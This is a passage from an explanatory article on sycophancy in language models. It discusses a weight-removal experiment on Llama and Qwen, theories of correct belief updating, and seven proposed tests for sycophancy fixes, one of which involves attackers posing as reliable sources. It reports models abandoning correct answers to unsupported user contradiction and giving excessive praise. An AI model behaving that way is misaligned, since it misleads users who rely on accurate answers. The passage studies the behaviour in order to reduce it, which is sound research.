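Some of the shared weights may also help the model repeat an option that the prompt has just named, which is narrower than updating. Both sets of examples were multiple-choice questions, and many included a sentence naming an option. The trivia control contained no such sentence, so it could not rule this out. In Llama, the intervention had less effect when a reliable source only doubted the model's wrong answer and named no other, reducing the movement away from that answer by about 15 percent (from 1.84 to 1.57). In Qwen, it reduced this movement by about a third, which is harder to explain by repetition.

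The weight experiments cover only two small open models, because outside researchers cannot examine the weights of Claude or GPT-5.6. The frontier models showed the same trade-off in their answers, which makes a shared mechanism plausible but does not establish one. Removing the weights also did not consistently reduce other behaviours called sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's poem.

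### How far a model should defer

Even a perfectly precise intervention would need a standard for correct updating, and researchers have not agreed on one. Bayes' rule gives the right update only if the prior and the source's reliability are known, which is rare in conversation. *AGM-Bench* uses the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Its vacuity principle requires a reasoner to simply add a claim that contradicts none of its beliefs, which suits novel facts well. But its success principle requires the reasoner to accept whatever new information it revises by. The theory therefore describes how to adjust other beliefs once a claim is accepted, but not how to decide whether to accept a user's unsupported assertion.

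Shapira and colleagues deliberately leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise. A model should reject a plainly false claim and accept a reliable correction. In less clear cases, the right weight depends on what the system is for and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a tutor who gives in to a confident pupil fails at the job, while an assistant that disputes a user's account of their own schedule is only irritating.

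Developers can still test for harm without settling every intermediate case. None of the studies above ran all of the following tests, and a safe intervention should pass each one separately, since a pooled score can hide a loss:

1. The model keeps answers that it reliably gets right when a user contradicts them without support.
2. It accepts a correction from a credible source as often as before when its own answer is wrong.
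3. It accepts a well-supported report that a fact has changed, even if its old answer was once true and it still holds that answer firmly.
4. It uses novel facts as well as before, an ability that Kim and colleagues' small networks partly lost when trained on text with errors.
5. Its acceptance of the same claim still rises with the reliability of the source, and the gap between good and poor sources does not shrink.
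6. When context and memory agree, its answers stay accurate and do not become longer, shorter or garbled, and its scores on unrelated tasks hold up.
7. The results carry over to new wordings, long documents, open questions and extended conversations, including some in which an attacker poses as a reliable source.
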